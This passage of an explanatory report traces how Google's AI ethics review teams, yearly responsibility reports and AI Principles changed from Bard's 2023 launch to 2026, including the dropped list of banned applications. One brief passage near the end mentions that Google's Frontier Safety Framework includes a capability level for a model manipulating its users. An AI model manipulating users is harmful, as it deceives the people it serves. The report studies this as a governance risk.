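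After testing for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human, Google limited how far it could use personal pronouns about itself, claim a human identity or otherwise suggest that it was human. This addressed one of the concerns from the LaMDA reviews. To help with accuracy, Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation and added a "Google it" button that suggested searches for checking an answer. Users could also rate responses and report problems.

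These were real precautions, and some match the guardrails and disclaimers that Gennai said the senior leaders had wanted. But they do not resolve the concerns of the reviewers, who, according to the Times, thought Bard was unready despite its safeguards. A search button helps only people who suspect an answer is wrong, and someone following a chatbot's confidently worded instructions for a dive may not think to check them.

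The case study does not mention the reviewers' objections or the escalation. Elsewhere in the report, Google said that it released generative AI to the public only after a product had incorporated "recommended or conditional mitigations". Bard may have met that condition, but the condition covers advice about how to make a product safer, and two of Gennai's reviewers had reportedly advised Google not to release Bard yet.

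Google also said that its decisions about what Bard could generate had shaped its company-wide content rules for generative AI, so at least some of those rules did not exist when the Bard team started work. The reviewers may have had to judge the chatbot partly without a settled standard, which would have made it easier for Gennai to think some of their assumptions were mistaken.

### What RAI-HCT did

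There is good evidence that Croak's researchers worked on LaMDA. Croak and Kathy Meier-Hellstern, the RAI-HCT director who spoke about adversarial testing in February 2023, co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced the model, along with many others. Much of the paper is about making LaMDA's answers safer and better grounded in fact. RAI-HCT may well have tested Bard too, since Google said that its research teams did adversarial testing alongside AI Principles reviews. But Google's case study did not name the group that tested Bard, and neither newspaper reported that RAI-HCT supported or opposed the launch. The two reviewers in the Times article worked for Gennai.

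Bloomberg's article makes this harder to see. Bloomberg says that "the group working on ethics" that Google had pledged to strengthen was now "disempowered and demoralized". Croak had made that pledge, to double the AI ethics staff, for RAI-HCT. In the next sentence, Bloomberg says that staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products had been told not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. That sounds more like Gennai's reviewers, who could advise against a launch. 9to5Google repeats both statements as though they were about the same teams.

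Morale may have been low in both groups. Bloomberg also quoted former researchers about how hard it was to work on ethical AI at Google after Timnit Gebru's departure. But products did not need RAI-HCT's approval, so an instruction not to block them would have affected its work much less than the reviewers'.

Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel replied that the company was still putting money into "the teams that work on applying our AI Principles". That phrase describes Gennai's reviewers better than Croak's researchers, although Croak used similar words about her own group. Gabriel did not say in that reply whether reviewers could still recommend against a launch.

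## What became of both groups and of the yearly reports, 2023 to 2026

Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team lost an important part of its work in 2023, the year Google launched Bard. The Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, took over ethics review of the Gemini models, which Google was building for Bard and many other products. The council was part of the laboratory that made the models, whereas Gennai's staff worked in the compliance office.

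Gennai's team apparently kept the job of reviewing products. In December 2023 Google put Gemini Pro into Bard and published a "system card", a new kind of document describing a model and the product built around it. Google wrote in it that its "AI Principles team" had assessed Bard's risks, and that the team's recommendations had led to more internal trials and adversarial testing before the first release. Google listed the safeguards that followed but didn't list any advice it had rejected.

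A chatbot could therefore go through one ethics review for the underlying model and another for the product. This saved effort, because dozens of products might use the same model and their reviewers could build on the model's review. But it also meant the company-wide reviewers no longer had the main say on the technology that mattered most to Google.

Google more than doubled its AI Principles reviews in 2023, to over 500, most of them for products and features that used generative AI. The "hundreds" it reported for 2022 were therefore probably no more than about 250. To handle the increase, Google began to fold the reviews into its general system for managing business risks, in which staff checked early product designs against laws, expected laws, technical standards and the AI Principles together.

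### Google splits the review team

In January 2024 WIRED reported that Gennai had left her post and that Google had split up her team of about 30 people. About 90 per cent of the team moved to Trust and Safety, where Gennai had worked before. If those 30 people handled most of the 500 reviews, each did about 17 in a year on average, as well as training colleagues and testing products.

Sundar Pichai explained the move in a memo to staff that April, *Building for our AI future*. He wrote that Google had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing AI, and that the change made responsibility and accountability clearer. The "other responsibility teams" almost certainly included Gennai's reviewers.

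A practical argument for the move was that Trust and Safety already measured how often Bard gave unsafe answers and checked whether the rates met launch goals. Reviewers may find it easier to delay a release when they can show that a product has missed its target than when they can offer only an ethical judgement.

Some of the hardest AI Principles cases had been about whether Google should offer a service at all. Counting unsafe answers would not have settled whether to sell software that reads emotions from faces, which the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) had held back in 2020. The former reviewers may have kept asking such questions in their new department, but they no longer had a separate team mainly for that work.

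### The researchers move to Google DeepMind

In the same memo, Pichai announced that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to work closer to the people developing the models. This must have included much of RAI-HCT, Marian Croak's group, where Google had gathered responsible AI researchers in 2021. But RAI-HCT also worked on human-centred technology, and it is unclear from Pichai's wording whether everyone doing that work moved too.

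Google repeated the announcement almost word for word in its May 2024 progress report, *End-to-end responsibility*. It named neither RAI-HCT nor Croak in that report or the next two, and had last used the group's full name in the 2022 edition. The group's researchers may still work together under another name, but nothing in the reports indicates that RAI-HCT survived the move as a separate group.

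By 2026 other people were speaking for Google on responsible AI. Laurie Richardson and Helen King presented that year's edition in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Richardson is vice president for Trust and Safety, which took in most of the reviewers, and King is vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, which took in the researchers.

The move addressed one weakness of RAI-HCT, that product teams could ignore its advice. A researcher at Google DeepMind has a chance to improve a model before any product team receives it, and the improvement then reaches every product that uses the model. But the researchers lost some of their independence, since they now worked for the laboratory whose models they were supposed to criticise.

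### What Google stopped reporting

Google's yearly reports changed along with the teams. The company had counted more than 100 reviews by the end of 2018 and hundreds by the middle of 2019, but the two latest editions, the *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) and the *Progress Report* (2026), give no count of reviews.

| Report | Reviews | Teams named | Deciding body named | Refusals disclosed |
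|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* | No figure in the account of governance | Responsible Innovation team, RAI-HCT | ATRC | General-purpose facial recognition, custom credit scoring |
| *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* | "Hundreds" in the year | Responsible Innovation team, RAI-HCT | ATRC | Public release of the image model Imagen |
| *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* | More than 500 in the year | "AI Principles", Trust & Safety and "Responsible AI" teams | None, only "senior-management oversight" | None |
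| *End-to-end responsibility* (May 2024) | None | Trust & Safety, "Responsible AI teams" | None | None |
| *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) | None | Trust & Safety, two "red teams" of testers | Unnamed "executive reviewers" | None |
| *Progress Report* (February 2026) | None | Content Adversarial Red Team, Novel AI Testing team | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, for models | None |

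Google replaced both teams' names with general descriptions in the 2023 edition, which it wrote before it split up the Responsible Innovation team and before the researchers left Google Research. It also stopped mentioning the ATRC. Google may have been preparing for the changes, or it may have wanted plainer labels for outside readers. It did not say in any later report that it had abolished the council, so the ATRC could have gone on meeting after 2022.

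The 2023 edition includes one project that reviewers restricted. Universal Dubbing translates a video and alters the speaker's lips to match the new language, so it could easily be used to make convincing fakes. In research with the University of Arizona, realistic dubbed videos helped people learn a language faster. The AI Principles reviewers approved the service for research and education only, with strict control over who could use it. Google later began to extend it to authorised partners.

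Some of the more than 500 reviews in 2023 probably ended in refusals that Google chose not to disclose, since both previous editions had included specific refusals. Refusals may still have been rare, because most of the reviews dealt with adding generative AI to products, where a filter or a warning will often satisfy a reviewer. Without disclosed refusals, outsiders have little evidence that a review can end in anything except approval with changes.

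Google now publishes a different figure, the number of exercises carried out by its Content Adversarial Red Team, whose members try to provoke harmful outputs before a launch. The team had carried out more than 150 by February 2025 and completed over 350 more in 2025 alone, which suggests a large increase in testing. The new figure does not replace the old one, because a red team looks for faults in a product that Google has already decided to build, while an AI Principles reviewer could ask whether Google should build it.

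Google's counts of research papers are also a poor guide to what became of Croak's side. In 2021 Google claimed more than 500 papers on "responsible innovation" since 2018, but in 2024 it claimed more than 300 on "Responsible AI" since 2012. It presumably defined the subject differently each time, so the figures can't show whether research declined or grew.

The later reports include independent checks on Google's procedures, which the company had previously asked readers to take largely on trust. By February 2025 the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace had certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and an outside assessor had rated Google Cloud's AI risk management "mature". These checks do not show whether a particular product should have launched.

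### The rewritten AI Principles

In February 2025, the same month as that report, Google replaced the AI Principles that its reviewers had applied since 2018. The new version had three themes (bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress) in place of the seven objectives. Google kept a version of the old social benefit test and said it would pursue AI work "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

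Google dropped the separate list of four kinds of application that it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. At the end of 2023, Google had still printed the list in full and said that the list "may evolve" with experience.

In her foreword to the 2025 report, Richardson explained that Google had new Principles because AI had become a general-purpose tool that billions of people used every day, and because bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had produced their own frameworks. Google said the update reflected what it was learning as AI advanced.

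These are fair reasons for revising a document from 2018, since a company that has to meet several outside standards may not need seven objectives of its own. But they do not explain why Google would give up a promise not to build weapons. The spread of chatbots and office software has little to do with whether a company should make technology that injures people. Google did not discuss dropping the list in the report.

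One objection is that a list of exclusions protects people differently from a test that weighs harms against benefits. Under the old charter, a reviewer who thought a project was a weapon could say that Google had ruled it out, whatever its benefits. The reviewer now has to show that the harms are too large compared with the benefits.

The change also undercut the surveillance framework that Gennai's team had piloted in 2022 to help reviewers apply one of the four exclusions. Reviewers could still use the framework to estimate harm, but a project that failed it would no longer be explicitly banned.

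But the old list was less strict than it might seem. It made an exception for risky projects with large enough benefits, and it banned weapons but allowed other military work.

In April 2026, Google made a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it. The 2018 charter might not have stopped the deal, because a general-purpose model is not itself a weapon. But reviewers would have had to consider how the military meant to use the model, and employees who opposed the deal could have held Google to a specific public promise, which the Project Maven protesters did not yet have.

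### Who reviews a launch in 2026

Google now reviews models separately from applications, the products that use those models. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Google said in February 2026 that applications go through a central review by risk experts, software that manages launches, and forums for particular kinds of application.

The AGI Futures Council sits above them, and its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. It makes recommendations about the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Google describes the council's role as advisory and does not say that it decides on launches.

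The new system seems to reach more products than the old one. In 2022 most teams could launch without an AI Principles review. In 2026 Google said its AI launches "undergo expert reviews" guided by the Principles. If that includes every AI launch, Google has closed the largest gap in the system that Gennai ran.

Reviewers also have more fixed rules than Gennai's reviewers did, who relied more on precedent. Since at least February 2025, Google has set requirements that depend on the type of product and its audience. For example, an application that generates pictures or video must include a reliable way to mark them as artificial, and one for children may need parental controls. Fixed requirements are quicker to apply and harder for a product team to dispute, but they work best for risks that have already been identified.

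It is less clear what happened to the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google did not mention in the 2026 report. The Launch Review forum may have replaced it, or the two may work side by side. Before Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, in 2024, more than 50 outside specialists advised on its benefits and dangers. A "council of senior internal experts in AI responsibility and safety", probably the Responsibility and Safety Council, then reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback but, in Google's account, did not decide on the release.

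Google has not said in its reports who sits on the Launch Review forum, how many releases it has refused or whether anyone can appeal. The forum belongs to Google DeepMind, so the laboratory that builds a model also approves it. The ATRC was hardly independent either, but its members came from Google's product, research and business divisions, and some had no model of their own to release.

The release of Gemini 3 in late 2025 shows what evidence the forum is likely to see. Google tested the model against its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could cause serious harm unless Google adds safeguards. One of the newer levels covers a model's ability to manipulate its users.

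Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and had outside companies, including Apollo Research, assess the model. It also published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to release. The outside testers could find problems, but Google still decided whether to approve the model. Google had disclosed much less about its reviews of LaMDA. In its 2022 report, it said how many there were, what the main concerns were, and that the ATRC had decided to put careful testing ahead of speed.

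Google reorganised its responsibility staff again in August 2026, moving Google DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal article by Erin Woo, which was based on an internal email. The unit tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. It may include researchers who once worked for Croak, though the summary does not cover its members' careers.

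DeepMind also changed leaders that month. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over from Demis Hassabis, who said in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would continue to advise the laboratory. Jeff Dean, Croak's manager in 2021, left his post as chief scientist to found a start-up. These accounts do not link the departures to the transfer of the responsibility unit.

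Some of the unit's staff objected to the transfer, telling managers that it would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups instead. The complaint about a narrower view is hard to reconcile with Pichai's explanation in 2024 that he was moving the Responsible AI researchers to Google DeepMind so that they could work closer to the models.
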